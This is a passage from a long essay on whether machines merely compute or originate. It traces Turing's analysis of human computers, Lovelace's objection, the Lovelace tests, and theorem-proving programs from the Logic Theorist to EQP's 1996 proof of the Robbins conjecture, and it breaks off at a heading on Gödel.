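When Turing (1936) wrote about a "computer", he too meant a person. He wanted to prove that no general procedure could decide whether any given formula of a certain logical system was provable. To do that, he first had to say exactly what a procedure is, so he asked what someone does when computing a number and simplified the answer step by step.

1. The person writes symbols on paper ruled into squares, like a child's arithmetic book. Using two dimensions is convenient but never necessary, so the paper can be a long tape, one square wide.
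2. There are only finitely many different symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would be so alike that nobody could tell them apart. Longer expressions can be strings of symbols, but the person then has to read them piece by piece. Nobody can see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.
3. The person can take in only a limited number of squares at once.
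4. What the person does next depends only on the symbols in view and on the person's "state of mind". There are finitely many of these states too, since infinitely many would again include some that were too alike to distinguish. This costs little, because a person can write more down instead of keeping more in mind.
5. All the work breaks down into operations too simple to divide further. In each one, the person changes at most one symbol or looks at squares a short distance away, and may also enter a new state of mind.

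Adding 47 and 38 on paper shows what "state of mind" means here. The person adds 7 and 8, writes 5 and goes into the state "carry one". In that state, the person adds 4 and 3 and writes 8, but would write 7 in the state "carry nothing". Carrying requires only these two states, however long the numbers are.

"We may now construct a machine to do the work of this computer," Turing wrote. The machine has one internal setting for each state of mind, and it scans as many squares as the person could see. A table lists what it does for each combination of setting and symbols: what to write, where to look and which setting comes next. That is essentially a Turing machine. (In the standard version, it sees one square at a time.)

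Turing offered a version without the phrase "state of mind", which some readers will object to. In this version, a person does a single step, then goes away and forgets the work. Before leaving, the person must write a note of instructions good enough for carrying out the next step and writing the next note. The note replaces the state of mind, and it is as public as the symbols on the tape. De Prony's sheets worked in nearly the same way. If a clerk fell ill halfway down a page, another clerk could have continued using only the last line and the rule for adding.

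In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing called a person carrying out written rules a "paper machine". He wrote that a person with paper, pencil and rubber, working under strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine, because they can do the work of any Turing machine once they have its table. Such a person is nearly the opposite of Descartes's universal instrument, because they follow each new set of rules exactly and contribute no judgement.

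Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose Cambridge lectures Turing had attended in 1939, wrote of Turing's machines: "These machines are humans who calculate." *Wittgenstein, Turing and Gödel*, a lecture abstract from the University of Göttingen, dates the remark to 1946 and leaves open whether Wittgenstein meant to embrace Turing's model or reject it. Lupacchini (2026), in *Wittgenstein, Turing, and the Intelligence of Games*, thinks the remark captures the core of Turing's argument, and cites the logician Robin Gandy, who observed that Turing's analysis never refers to calculating machines. This seems right as history. Turing derived his machines from people calculating, so the resemblance between the two can't be independent evidence that the mind is a machine.

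Wittgenstein went on to describe a game in which the rules lead to a senseless instruction. Suppose each rule in a numbered list produces a row of digits, and one rule is to take the first digit from the first row, the second from the second, and so on. If this is rule ten, then for its tenth digit the player must copy the digit they are about to write. Someone who only follows the rules gets stuck there, as a machine would, while someone who thinks about them can see what has gone wrong. However, a programmer could also give a second machine a rule for spotting this particular trap.

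### Choosing the formula

Turing's argument shows that a machine can model a person who is following rules. That includes the people in de Prony's third group, at least where their instructions were complete. But the argument doesn't show that a machine can model how Adrien-Marie Legendre, the only member of the first group de Prony named, decided which formula to use.

The limit comes from the fourth step, which says that only the visible symbols and one of finitely many states of mind determine what the person does. For a clerk, this is almost part of the job description. Turing said in 1950, in a passage Lupacchini quotes, that the human computer "has no authority to deviate" from the rules in any detail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, a person can work through a Turing machine's program without insight, intuition or ingenuity. For a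 mathematician looking for a formula, however, the fourth step is a claim about psychology that needs its own evidence. Kurt Gödel rejected it for the mind in general, arguing that the mind keeps developing and that the number of its distinguishable states may increase without limit.

A mechanist can reply that Legendre was following rules too, without being aware of them. People speak grammatically without being able to state the grammar they use, so a mathematician's inability to say how an idea arrived is poor evidence that no rule produced it. In his 1950 paper, Turing distinguished *rules of conduct*, which a person can know and act on, from *laws of behaviour*, which describe what a person's body does whether or not the person knows them. We can't conclude that there are no such laws just because we haven't found them. Turing had written a small program that answered any sixteen-figure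 number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the next one.

This reply keeps mechanism possible, but it relies on a different kind of rule from those in the 1936 analysis. A clerk consults the rules on the sheet and can check a line against them, but nobody consults a law of behaviour. If such laws governed Legendre's choices, and a computer could calculate what they imply, he would be a machine in the computational sense but still not a mere computer. A machine that chose good formulas would be better evidence for mechanism, because it would prove that some set of rules is enough for the task, though not that Legendre's brain used the same rules or any of that kind.

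## The Analytical Engine and Lovelace's objection

Charles Babbage designed his Difference Engine to do the work of de Prony's clerks. It could only add, and somebody still had to calculate the top line of each table by hand. He later designed the Analytical Engine to carry out any calculation whose steps people could state. Babbage lectured on it in Turin in 1840, and Luigi Menabrea, a military engineer, published an account in French two years later. Ada Lovelace translated it and added long notes, which she wrote in close collaboration with Babbage. The English version of 1843, Menabrea and Lovelace's *Sketch of The Analytical Engine Invented by Charles Babbage*, opens by dividing mathematics into a "mechanical" part, which follows fixed laws that matter can carry out, and a part that needs reasoning. Nobody built a full-scale engine, so the notes are the fullest description of its more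 advanced abilities, according to *Lovelace and Babbage and the Creation of the 1843 Notes*.

### What people could have ordered it to do

The engine would have stored numbers on columns and done arithmetic on them in a separate unit called the mill. Punched cards, like those that controlled the patterns in Jacquard looms, would have controlled both. One set of cards selected the operations, and another selected the columns that supplied the numbers and received the results. Lovelace, in *Notes by the Translator*, explained that the engine could reuse the same cards. Eliminating nine unknowns from ten equations, for example, takes 330 rounds of two multiplications and a subtraction, but three operation cards would be enough. The engine could also switch to different steps when it reached a particular result. Lovelace thought it might compose elaborate music, if someone could express the relations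 between musical sounds in a form that suited it.

Her longest example, in Note G, is a program for the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appears in formulas for adding up powers of whole numbers. She labelled them $B_1, B_3, B_5$ and so on, and used a formula that gives each one in terms of those before it:

$$0 = -\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2n-1}{2n+1} + B_1\,\frac{2n}{2} + B_3\,\frac{2n(2n-1)(2n-2)}{2\cdot 3\cdot 4} + \dots + B_{2n-1}.$$

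When $n = 1$, the formula reduces to $-\frac{1}{6} + B_1 = 0$, so $B_1 = \frac{1}{6}$. With that value and $n = 2$, it becomes $-\frac{3}{10} + \frac{1}{3} + B_3 = 0$, so $B_3 = -\frac{1}{30}$.

Twenty-five operation cards are enough to calculate the whole sequence of Bernoulli numbers. The first six calculate the opening fraction. Card 7 is a subtraction that gives zero if $n$ is 1, in which case the number is finished and the engine skips to the end. Otherwise the engine calculates the next term, then repeats cards 13 to 23 once for each further term. The last two cards store the answer and add 1 to $n$ so the engine can start on the next number. Given the earlier numbers, the hundredth would take 1,092 operations and no extra operation cards.

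The program consists entirely of instructions. Lovelace mentioned simpler ways of calculating the numbers, but chose this formula because it better demonstrated what the engine could do. The engine had no part in that choice or in deriving the formula.

### Four claims in one sentence

Lovelace began Note G by warning that people tend to overrate a new thing at first and then undervalue it once they find that they expected too much, a pattern close to the AI effect. To prevent this, she stated that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". It could follow mathematical analysis but had "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths", and it was meant to help people use what they already knew. She also expected the engine to benefit mathematics indirectly, because people would understand mathematics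 better by putting it into a form that suited the engine.

Later writers have found at least four claims about machines in this passage: that a machine never originates anything, that it never surprises us, that its maker deserves the credit for what it does, and that someone must already know the method.

Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything, but she made this claim about that engine alone. She came close to saying that it could do *only* what we know how to order it to do, although she never wrote "only". She did not claim that the engine would never surprise anyone. In Note F, she stressed that people need to know the series of operations but need not have worked out the result, and she hoped the engine would reach values that were practically unattainable by hand. She also suggested inventing arbitrary laws for series to see what numbers came out, though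 she expected little from this beyond "philosophical amusement".

The stricter versions came a century later, when newspapers began writing about electronic brains. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications*, quotes the computing pioneer Douglas Hartree, who wrote in 1946 that the machines could "only do precisely what they are instructed to do". Three years later, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson objected that a machine answers only the problems people give it, by a method "prearranged by its operator".

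### Surprise and consequences

The claim that machines never surprise us is the easiest to refute. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) reported that they surprised him "with great frequency", mostly because he was careless in working out what to expect. He might assume that the voltage was the same at two points, forget that this was an assumption, and get an unexpected result. Lovelace's program could have surprised her in a similar way. The fourth operation in her printed table has a division the wrong way round, and an engine that followed the table exactly would have given 3/2 as the first Bernoulli number instead of 1/6.

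A surprise of this kind only shows that somebody made a mistake. Turing's better reply was that people can know a rule without knowing its consequences. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that a mind presented with a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it, and so to see no merit in "the mere working out of consequences". But someone who knows the formula for the Bernoulli numbers doesn't automatically know the hundredth one. Similarly, someone can know a set of axioms that fits on a page or two without knowing the theorems that follow from it. Anyone who dismisses a machine's proof because it was already implicit in the axioms would have to dismiss a human proof for the same reason.

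This settles the claim about surprise, but it doesn't do much for machines, since a roulette wheel surprises people too.

### Originality and credit

Turing expected critics to say that when a machine surprised him, the surprise came from his own creative act and reflected no credit on the machine. He replied that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act. So the observer's contribution is no reason to deny credit to machines in particular. However, his reply doesn't address the programmer's contribution, which could also be a reason to credit people instead of the machine.

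Turing answered the claim that machines never originate anything by asking who can be certain that their own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching", or the effect of well-known general principles. If students can be original despite their teachers' influence, a programmer's influence doesn't automatically rule out originality in a machine. But this doesn't show that any given machine is original, because a teacher or programmer sometimes supplies the whole answer, as Lovelace did with the Bernoulli program.

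One reasonable way to divide the credit is to ask how much of the help was specific to the result. Someone who teaches a child to read contributes to everything the child later writes, but is not a co-author of it. By this standard the engine would deserve no credit for the method behind the Bernoulli numbers. The engineers who train a language model without knowing how to prove a certain theorem deserve little credit for the idea of its proof. (The mathematicians whose papers it learned from may deserve more.)

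Turing also suggested what originating might look like. He thought that in most minds a new idea produces less than one idea in response, and the effect dies away. In a few minds, one idea sets off a whole theory, as a single neutron can set off a growing reaction in a large enough atomic pile. He asked whether anyone could make a machine "super-critical" in this sense, but admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument.

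Turing had a stronger argument against treating Lovelace's statement as a limit on what the engine could ever do. The Analytical Engine was a universal machine, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any digital machine that originated things, if such a machine were possible. Neither Lovelace nor Babbage had any reason to think of this in 1843. Hartree also left open whether engineers could build equipment that learned. Lovelace was right about the engine running the cards she described, but her denial that it could anticipate mathematical truths does not extend to every program. Models that prove new theorems are counterexamples to the wider claim, unless someone else deserves all the credit for each proof.

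### Whether someone must know the method

The claim about method matters most to the argument about mere computers. In his 1951 radio lecture, Turing accepted that Lovelace's words described how people were using computers. Mathematicians planned the whole procedure in advance, like a military operation, and wanted as little doubt as possible about what would happen. He also accepted that a machine can only do what we *do* order it to do, since anything else would be a fault. But he argued that we don't need to understand what our orders will lead to, any more than we need to understand germination to plant a seed. If a program did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine had originated it.

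Turing's main example was a machine that learns. In the 1950 paper, he estimated that a program could converse well enough to pass for a person if it had about $10^9$ binary digits of storage, half the capacity of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people could write it in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He proposed instead writing a simpler program, comparable to a child's mind, and educating it. Rewards would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and punishments less likely. Because these signals carry so little information, the teacher would also need a language for giving orders. Turing had tried to teach one such machine himself, but thought his methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

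Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". This is his most direct answer to the claim that someone must know the method. It also weakens the claim that the maker deserves all the credit.

The idea of a learning machine seems paradoxical, because a machine's rules are supposed to describe everything it will ever do, yet learning would have to change them. Turing answered that the rules for learning stay the same, while the rules acquired by learning are temporary. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because ordinary laws can change while it stays in force. Language models have the same two levels, since engineers write only the training procedure. Turing's reply therefore refutes the claim that someone must know a method for the task itself, though someone must still know a method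 for learning.

Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher. He illustrated searching with a checkable task, finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A machine that tries 51, then 52 and so on reaches the answer, 81, on its thirty-first attempt. This is McCarthy's method of trying everything, and it is practical here only because there are just 149 candidates.

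### A test made only of requests

Turing's imitation game is a way of judging a machine without first deciding who deserves the credit. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in another room to work out which is which. The interrogator can ask for anything that can be put into words, but the machine doesn't have to do everything it is asked. In one of Turing's examples, the interrogator requests a sonnet about the Forth Bridge and the witness answers, "I never could write poetry." The witness then takes about thirty seconds to add two five-digit numbers and gets a total that is 100 too low, much as a person might.

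Jefferson had demanded more in 1949, saying that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing responded by imagining an oral examination of a machine about its sonnet, which compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would fit the metre, and the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. A machine playing back recorded answers couldn't keep this up unless it had an impossibly large store of them. Good answers are therefore evidence that nobody simply put the poem into the machine, though they don't prove that it felt anything.

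The result also depends on who is asking. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, treats the game as a way people come to judge something intelligent, not as a test of whether it really is. Someone chatting casually with a language model may accept it as intelligent, while an expert who probes it for weaknesses may not. Both are judges in a sort of Turing test, so Rapaport thinks it makes little sense to ask whether models have passed "the" test.

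### What the observer contributes

Turing had made a related point in his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*. He wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. We are little tempted to call it intelligent if we can explain and predict what it does. Two people may therefore disagree about whether the same machine is intelligent because one of them has found out its rules.

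Turing suggested a chess experiment, and had already done something like it. One person works through a written chess program with pencil and paper. In another room, a weak player plays against either this program or another weak player, and may find it hard to tell which. He wrote that playing against such a program gives a definite feeling of facing something alive. The person working through the rules would presumably not have that feeling.

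In the BBC discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), Turing extended the point to brains. He said that once people can see cause and effect working themselves out in a brain, they regard it as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work" rather than thinking. The 1950 paper makes a similar point by comparing the mind to an onion. When we explain one of the mind's functions mechanically, we decide that it was only a skin around the real mind and peel it off. Turing wondered whether we would ever reach the real mind, or only a last skin with nothing in it.

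Proudfoot concludes that Turing thought of intelligence the way some philosophers think of colour. On their theory, a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. Similarly, a machine is intelligent if it seems intelligent to an average interrogator who can ask about almost anything. Proudfoot points out that the game measures the interrogator's reaction. In the 1952 discussion, the mathematician Max Newman also took Turing's rules to forbid going "behind the scenes" to criticise the machine's method, and Turing agreed. Proudfoot's interpretation explains the game's design well. However, the 1948 remark could also be about what makes people *call* something intelligent, without implying that their reaction makes it so.

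On either interpretation, the remark about donkey-work is a problem for people who stop calling a machine intelligent as soon as they learn how it works. If seeing the causes were enough to show that there was no thinking, a complete science of the brain would show that nobody had ever thought. But an explanation can still be a good reason to change one's mind about a machine's intelligence if it shows that the machine can do less than it seemed to. For example, someone who discovers that a chess program is replaying a memorised game has learned that it will fail when the opponent makes a different move.

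### The Lovelace tests

Turing thought that a learning machine's teacher should be an able schoolmaster whom the project forbade any detailed knowledge of its inner workings. In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci made a stronger sort of ignorance the criterion for creativity. They thought that a machine could pass Turing's test by trickery, and wanted one that took Lovelace's objection seriously. A system passes their test if:

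1. it produces some output, such as a story;
2. it does so by a process that it can repeat, and not through a hardware fault;
3. its makers, or others with the same knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it did so from its design, its stored knowledge and its basic functions.

Bringsjord and Ferrucci built Brutus, a program that writes short stories about betrayal. It fails the Lovelace Test because they can explain how it produces the stories. The idea behind the test is that if a program's makers can't explain an output, they can't have put it there.

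The third condition is a problem because it depends partly on what the makers understand. Suppose two teams build identical programs, but only one team studies its program carefully enough to understand it. The careless team's program could pass while the other failed, although both would write the same stories. A program could also stop counting as creative because its makers had learned more about it.

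Whether a trained network passes the test depends on what counts as an explanation. The makers of even a small network that reads handwritten digits usually can't say why it misread a particular smudged 4 as a 9, though they can repeat all the arithmetic that led to the answer. If repeating the arithmetic counts as an explanation, no ordinary computer program can ever pass, because its makers could always trace the steps given enough time. If it doesn't, the digit reader's mistake is enough for it to pass, since the test doesn't require good output. Language models then pass even more easily, although researchers can now trace some of what happens inside them, and each explanation they find would count against the models' creativity.

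The computer scientist Mark Riedl removed the condition about the makers in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014). In his version, a judge asks for a type of work, such as a story, poem or picture, and adds any requirements that can be stated in ordinary language. One example asks for a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct the boy, and the girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The system passes if the judge is satisfied that the result is a story and meets the requirements. The judge can then make the request harder, and the system's score is the average number of rounds it passes with different judges.

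Riedl's test is a better test of what a machine can do on request. A judge who picks five requirements from a list of a thousand has more than eight trillion combinations to choose from, so the makers can't have prepared a story for each. But the work only has to meet the requirements, so it doesn't have to be original or good. Riedl also has a referee reject requests that would be unrealistic for an average person. That is fair to a machine that writes stories, but the referee would have to reject a request to prove an open conjecture in mathematics.

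## Programs that looked for proofs, 1956 to 1996

Programmers began asking computers for proofs in 1956, long before anyone could ask one for a story. A proof can be judged without relying on taste, by checking whether each step follows. The requests became harder over the next forty years. Programmers asked the Logic Theorist to prove theorems that were already in a book, AM to find something interesting, and EQP to settle a question that several good mathematicians had failed to answer.

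### The Logic Theorist

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, which Newell and Simon (1956) described in *The Logic Theory Machine*. They gave it theorems to prove from the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. These theorems concern "not", "or" and "implies". Number 2.45, for example, states that not-(P or Q) implies not-P.

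*Principia* derives its theorems from a few axioms by substituting statements for letters, swapping expressions for their definitions, and applying *modus ponens*. So a computer could apply every rule to the axioms in every possible way, do the same to the results, and stop when it reached the theorem to be proved. Newell, Shaw and Simon called this the British Museum algorithm, after the idea that monkeys at typewriters would eventually reproduce all the books in the museum. It resembles McCarthy's machine that tries every possible text, except that it produces only valid proofs.

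The algorithm would eventually find every provable theorem, because every proof has finitely many lines and the algorithm eventually reaches each line that the rules allow, but in practice it finds almost none. If each line of a proof allows ten possible next lines, there are $10^{20}$ proofs of twenty lines, and a computer that generated a million of them a second would need about three million years to generate them all. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that theorem 2.45 would take thousands of years, in a passage that the logician Hao Wang (1960) quotes in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics*.

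Like McCarthy's machine, the algorithm shows that we can't distinguish an intelligent system from a mere computer by what it can do in principle. Efficiency, meaning how much of the search a system avoids, is a better candidate.

The Logic Theorist avoided much of it by working backwards from the theorem. For 2.45, it could look for a known theorem that ends in something of the same shape. Theorem 2.16 states that (A implies B) implies (not-B implies not-A). If A is P and B is "P or Q", the second half of 2.16 is 2.45. By *modus ponens*, the program then only has to prove the first half, that P implies (P or Q). That is theorem 2.2, so the proof is finished. If the first half had not been a known theorem, the program would have made it the new goal and worked backwards from there.

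Rules of thumb like this, or *heuristics*, save time but don't guarantee success. The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems. It took 12 minutes to prove 2.45 and stopped without proving 2.31 after 23 minutes. Most of its 14 failures came from running out of time or memory, but its makers knew that its methods could not prove one of the theorems and suspected the same of another.

It also improved on the book once, with a new and better proof of a theorem that History of Information identifies as 2.85. Russell replied to the news that he wished he and Whitehead had known of the possibility before they "wasted ten years doing it by hand", according to a biography of Simon quoted in Man Without Qualities' *Principia Mathematica* (2010). The three authors tried to publish a short article with the program as co-author, but *The Logic Theorist and its children* reports that the *Journal of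 Symbolic Logic* apparently would not print a paper written partly by a machine.

### A faster and duller method

Wang spent the summer of 1958 at an IBM laboratory and wrote a program that proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes. It proved theorem 2.45 in about 3 seconds and theorem 2.31 in about 6. All of the more than 200 theorems in the first five chapters took 37 minutes. The computer spent most of that time reading input and printing.

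His program in effect tries to make the statement false, taking it apart one connective (such as "not" or "or") at a time, instead of looking for useful earlier theorems. Theorem 2.45 is false only if not-(P or Q) is true and not-P is false, which means "P or Q" is false and P is true. But "P or Q" can be false only if P is false, so the attempt fails and the theorem holds. Every step removes a connective, so the procedure always stops, with either a proof or a counterexample.

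Newell, Shaw and Simon had rejected truth tables, another mechanical method, because the method does not produce a proof in Whitehead and Russell's sense. Wang could not see why his own proofs were less acceptable. He also thought it unfair to argue for heuristics by comparing them with a particularly inefficient algorithm. There was no need, he wrote, to kill a chicken with a butcher's knife, and the Logic Theorist had failed even to kill the chicken. This is a fair criticism of the Logic Theorist as a way of proving theorems. It matters less if the aim was to imitate how people find proofs, since few people work through a statement as Wang's program does.

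Wang's result also complicates the idea that efficiency distinguishes intelligence from automation. His program was much more efficient than the Logic Theorist, but one of de Prony's clerks could have followed its rules without making any choices. So efficiency can be a sign of intelligence only where nobody has a quick procedure to give the machine. The next five chapters of *Principia* use the predicate calculus, which adds words such as "all" and "some". Turing had ruled out a general decision procedure for this system in 1936, so these chapters might have been a harder test. But Wang found, to his surprise, that all their theorems in the predicate calculus belong to a simple part of it that a procedure can decide. Another of his programs proved about 85 per cent of these theorems in an hour.

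Wang saw this as a way of "buying originality with plodding", and thought that machines might make turns that people were not used to taking. He also tried an open task, in which a program made up its own statements and kept the theorems that were not trivial. In an hour it formed and tested about 14,000 statements and stored about 1,000 as theorems. Wang was disappointed, because the program proved statements easily but its rules for recognising triviality were too crude to throw out enough of the ones not worth proving.

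### AM and the search for interesting mathematics

Douglas Lenat took on that problem in AM, the program he described in his 1976 doctoral thesis. AM started with simple concepts about sets and lists and looked for more concepts, and conjectures about them, that were worth having, but it did not prove anything. Each concept had 25 slots for such things as its definition, examples, generalisations and what made it interesting. AM kept a list of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, scored each task by the reasons for doing it, and worked on the one with the highest score. Lenat also gave it a few hundred heuristics, some to propose tasks or ways of making new concepts and others to rate the results.

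AM arrived at numbers by starting from a definition of list equality that Lenat supplied. Two lists are equal if both are empty, or if their first items are the same and the rest of one list equals the rest of the other. Without the condition on first items, any two lists of the same length count as equal. AM made a generalisation of this kind, and another heuristic then replaced every item in a list with the letter T, so that lists of the same length became identical. A list of three Ts can serve as the number 3, and joining two lists adds their numbers.

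AM then moved on to multiplication and divisors. One of its heuristics was to define the overlap between two concepts when some but not all examples of one were also examples of the other. In this way AM picked out the primes, the numbers with exactly two divisors. It then restricted addition to primes, looked at the sums, and conjectured that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach had suggested much the same thing in 1742. AM also applied the conjecture to geometry, where it implies that any angle up to 180 degrees is within one degree of the sum of two angles that each measure 0, 1 or a prime number of degrees.

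Most of AM's other concepts were well known or useless. One tested whether two things were equal and then put the answer, true or false, into a set. AM also stopped producing new ideas, and Lenat at first thought this was because it could not invent heuristics for the new subjects it had reached.

In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used the program of that name as an example of a wider fault in AI research, the building of impressive programs whose techniques remain obscure. Lenat agreed with much of this. He admitted that the over 240 rules he had listed separately were more like 150 in the code, some of them very large. He also said that much of AM's power lay in writing and testing tiny programs in LISP, McCarthy's programming language, but he denied that the code for doing so was specific to mathematics.

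By then Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, had already offered a different explanation of AM's success. AM made new concepts by changing small pieces of LISP, and these changes often gave good mathematics "only because of the deep relationship between LISP and Mathematics". In the list example, deleting one condition from a short definition turns equality into sameness of number. When Lenat applied similar changes to heuristics, the results were almost always useless. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), concluded that the choice of representation was crucial, and asked "where the meaning really resides" in the concepts such programs find.

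Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, examines AM's step from lists to numbers. AM produced rows of Ts, and Lenat connected them with what they stand for by naming them "Numbers". The heuristic behind the step ran only once. It could recognise only a few ways of grouping lists, and it could not use its own results as material for another step. Since its single use led to AM's most important discovery, the heuristic looks uncomfortably like help with that particular result.

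Nobody established how much of AM's success came from Lenat and how much from LISP. Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, complained that Lenat and his co-authors had by then given three different explanations for it without testing any of them. Dietterich suspected that there were so many interesting concepts near AM's starting point that even a blind search would find many of them. A student named Weimin Shen had already shown that applying a few operations by brute force leads to addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms, without altering any LISP definitions. If Dietterich was right, both Lenat's heuristics and AM itself deserve less credit.

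Ritchie (1991), in *Learning from AM*, noted that very little later research had built on AM's apparent breakthrough. AM could answer an open request because Lenat had turned "interesting" into scores and rules, but with those standards it never got much beyond elementary number theory.

### The Robbins conjecture

In 1996 William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory gave his program EQP (for "equational prover") a question that was more than sixty years old. It concerns Boolean algebra, the algebra of "or" and "not". Write $x + y$ for "x or y" and $n(x)$ for "not x". Edward Huntington had shown in the 1930s that all the laws of Boolean algebra follow from three equations. Two of them state that the order and the grouping of a sum make no difference, and the third is

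$$n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x.$$

Herbert Robbins conjectured that a slightly simpler equation could take its place:

$$n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.$$

"Or" and "not" obey this equation. The hard part is to prove that *anything* obeying Robbins's equation and the two rules about sums must obey all the other laws, such as the law that two negations cancel out. Robbins and Huntington could not prove it. The logician Alfred Tarski worked on the problem and gave it to his students at Berkeley.

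People had done some of the work before EQP started. Obermiller (1997) tells how Larry Wos, McCune's colleague, suggested adding further assumptions to see which of them would settle the question. Asked what this would tell a mathematician, Wos said "Nothing", but thought it would tell a gambler a lot. In the early 1980s, as McCune records in *Robbins Algebra Lemmas*, Steve Winker proved that it would be enough to have two elements $C$ and $D$ for which

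$$n(C + D) = n(C).$$

McCune asked EQP to show that such a pair always exists. The program assumed that there was none and derived consequences from Robbins's equation until it reached a contradiction. It did this by fitting equations into one another. For example, put $n(a+b)$ for $x$ and $a + n(b)$ for $y$ in Robbins's equation. The part $n(x + n(y))$ then becomes $n(n(a+b) + n(a+n(b)))$, which equals $a$ by the same equation. This gives a new one:

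$$n(n(n(a + b) + a + n(b)) + a) = n(a + b).$$

Every new equation can be combined with the others to produce more, so their number soon becomes unmanageable. Even a single match can be a problem, because order makes no difference in a sum. The program may be able to match two sums of $n$ terms in as many as $n!$ ways, as Hurd (2004) explains in *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture*. For ten terms, that is 3,628,800 ways. EQP treated reordered sums as the same expression, considered only some of the possible matches, and did not look inside terms that earlier substitutions had brought in. McCune also set a length limit, so EQP discarded very long equations.

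EQP started on 2 October and produced a proof on 10 October. McCune told the *New York Times* that he was "amazed". The proof had 15 steps, and he and several outside mathematicians checked it by hand.

EQP found an argument that people could read. The computer proof of the four-colour theorem, twenty years earlier, was very different. That theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed that a smallest map needing a fifth colour would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, and a computer checked that none of them could occur in such a map. People had the idea, but the checking took 1,200 hours of computing, and nobody could follow all of it. The mathematician Frank Bonsall, quoted in a Boston Review essay, objected that personal understanding is impossible if part of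 the argument is "hidden away in a box". The Department of Energy, which paid for the EQP research, also stressed that EQP was a general-purpose program, whereas earlier attempts on famous theorems had used software written for the purpose.

### Why people went on calling them computers

In December 1996 the *New York Times* described the AI effect almost as a matter of course when it reported that the proof "would have been called creative if a human had thought of it". Six days later Dubuque (1996), at MIT, reposted some old thoughts about brute force and intuition and commented that nothing new needed to be said.

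One explanation, which Wos accepted, is that people were evading the evidence. He said some mathematicians had become defensive because people "don't want to think any machine can do something they can't do". The trouble over listing the Logic Theorist as an author also fits, although a journal may have reasonable doubts about an author that can't answer letters. So does the way people stop calling a machine "creative" once they can see its method, as in Turing's remark about donkey-work.

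In *The AI Effect* (2023), the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin found that people who had read about advances in AI rated attributes that seem distinctively human as more essential to being human than did people who had read about something unrelated. Those who read about AI may have been protecting human status. But some participants may have taken "essential" to mean "what sets us apart", in which case it makes sense to change their ratings after learning that machines have caught up on some attributes. People could also change their views of what is essential to being human without thinking any less of the machine.

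The other explanation is that people learned something about the tasks. Before Wang, it was reasonable to think that proving the theorems in *Principia* took insight, but he showed that a short list of rules was enough. The programs also didn't lead to the wider abilities their makers expected. In the late 1950s Newell and Simon predicted that computers would match people in mathematics, chess, music and psychotherapy within a decade, and this did not happen. Proving theorems well is good evidence of wider ability in a person, who can usually learn to do many other things, but it turned out to be much weaker evidence in a program. The Logic Theorist could do only logic, and AM soon stopped producing new results.

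One way to tell learning from evasion is to see whether people apply the lower estimate to one another. They could do so fairly easily for *Principia*, since Wang's method makes proving theorem 2.45 an exercise for students. But nobody concluded from EQP's proof of the Robbins conjecture that the problem had been easy, or that Tarski should have solved it. Critics could instead point out that EQP found the proof by going through an enormous number of equations that no person would have had the patience for. This is a legitimate reason to draw a different conclusion from the same fifteen-step proof when a program finds it. But it depends on people finding proofs in some better way, and when Wos asked mathematicians how they did it, none could say precisely.

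The people closest to EQP did not ask for a new label either. Wos described such programs as loyal assistants and thought they were strong because they did *not* imitate the human mind. On the day of the *Times* story, Burkhead (1996) pointed out in *breakthrough in AI* that people had given the program its conjecture and that it could not write its own successor.

Even so, EQP counts against the view that the results of 2026 were the first to take a machine beyond mere computing. McCune specified the rules for deriving equations and choosing among them, but nobody specified the fifteen steps of the proof. If those are the steps that count, EQP was already more than a mere computer in 1996. But the amount the asker had to contribute had not changed much. McCune had to put the problem into EQP's notation, choose Winker's condition as the target and set the maximum length of the equations to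 keep, and he could only ask about equations.

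## Gödel's theorem and the question no machine is said to answer

EQP settled a question that had defeated several good mathematicians. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas had argued that for any machine there is also a question that a person can answer and the machine cannot. He based this on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel had proved thirty years earlier. If Lucas was right, people are not machines in the computational sense, which rules out the only version of the "people are machines too" reply that could persuade a doubter.

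### How a sentence can state that it has no proof

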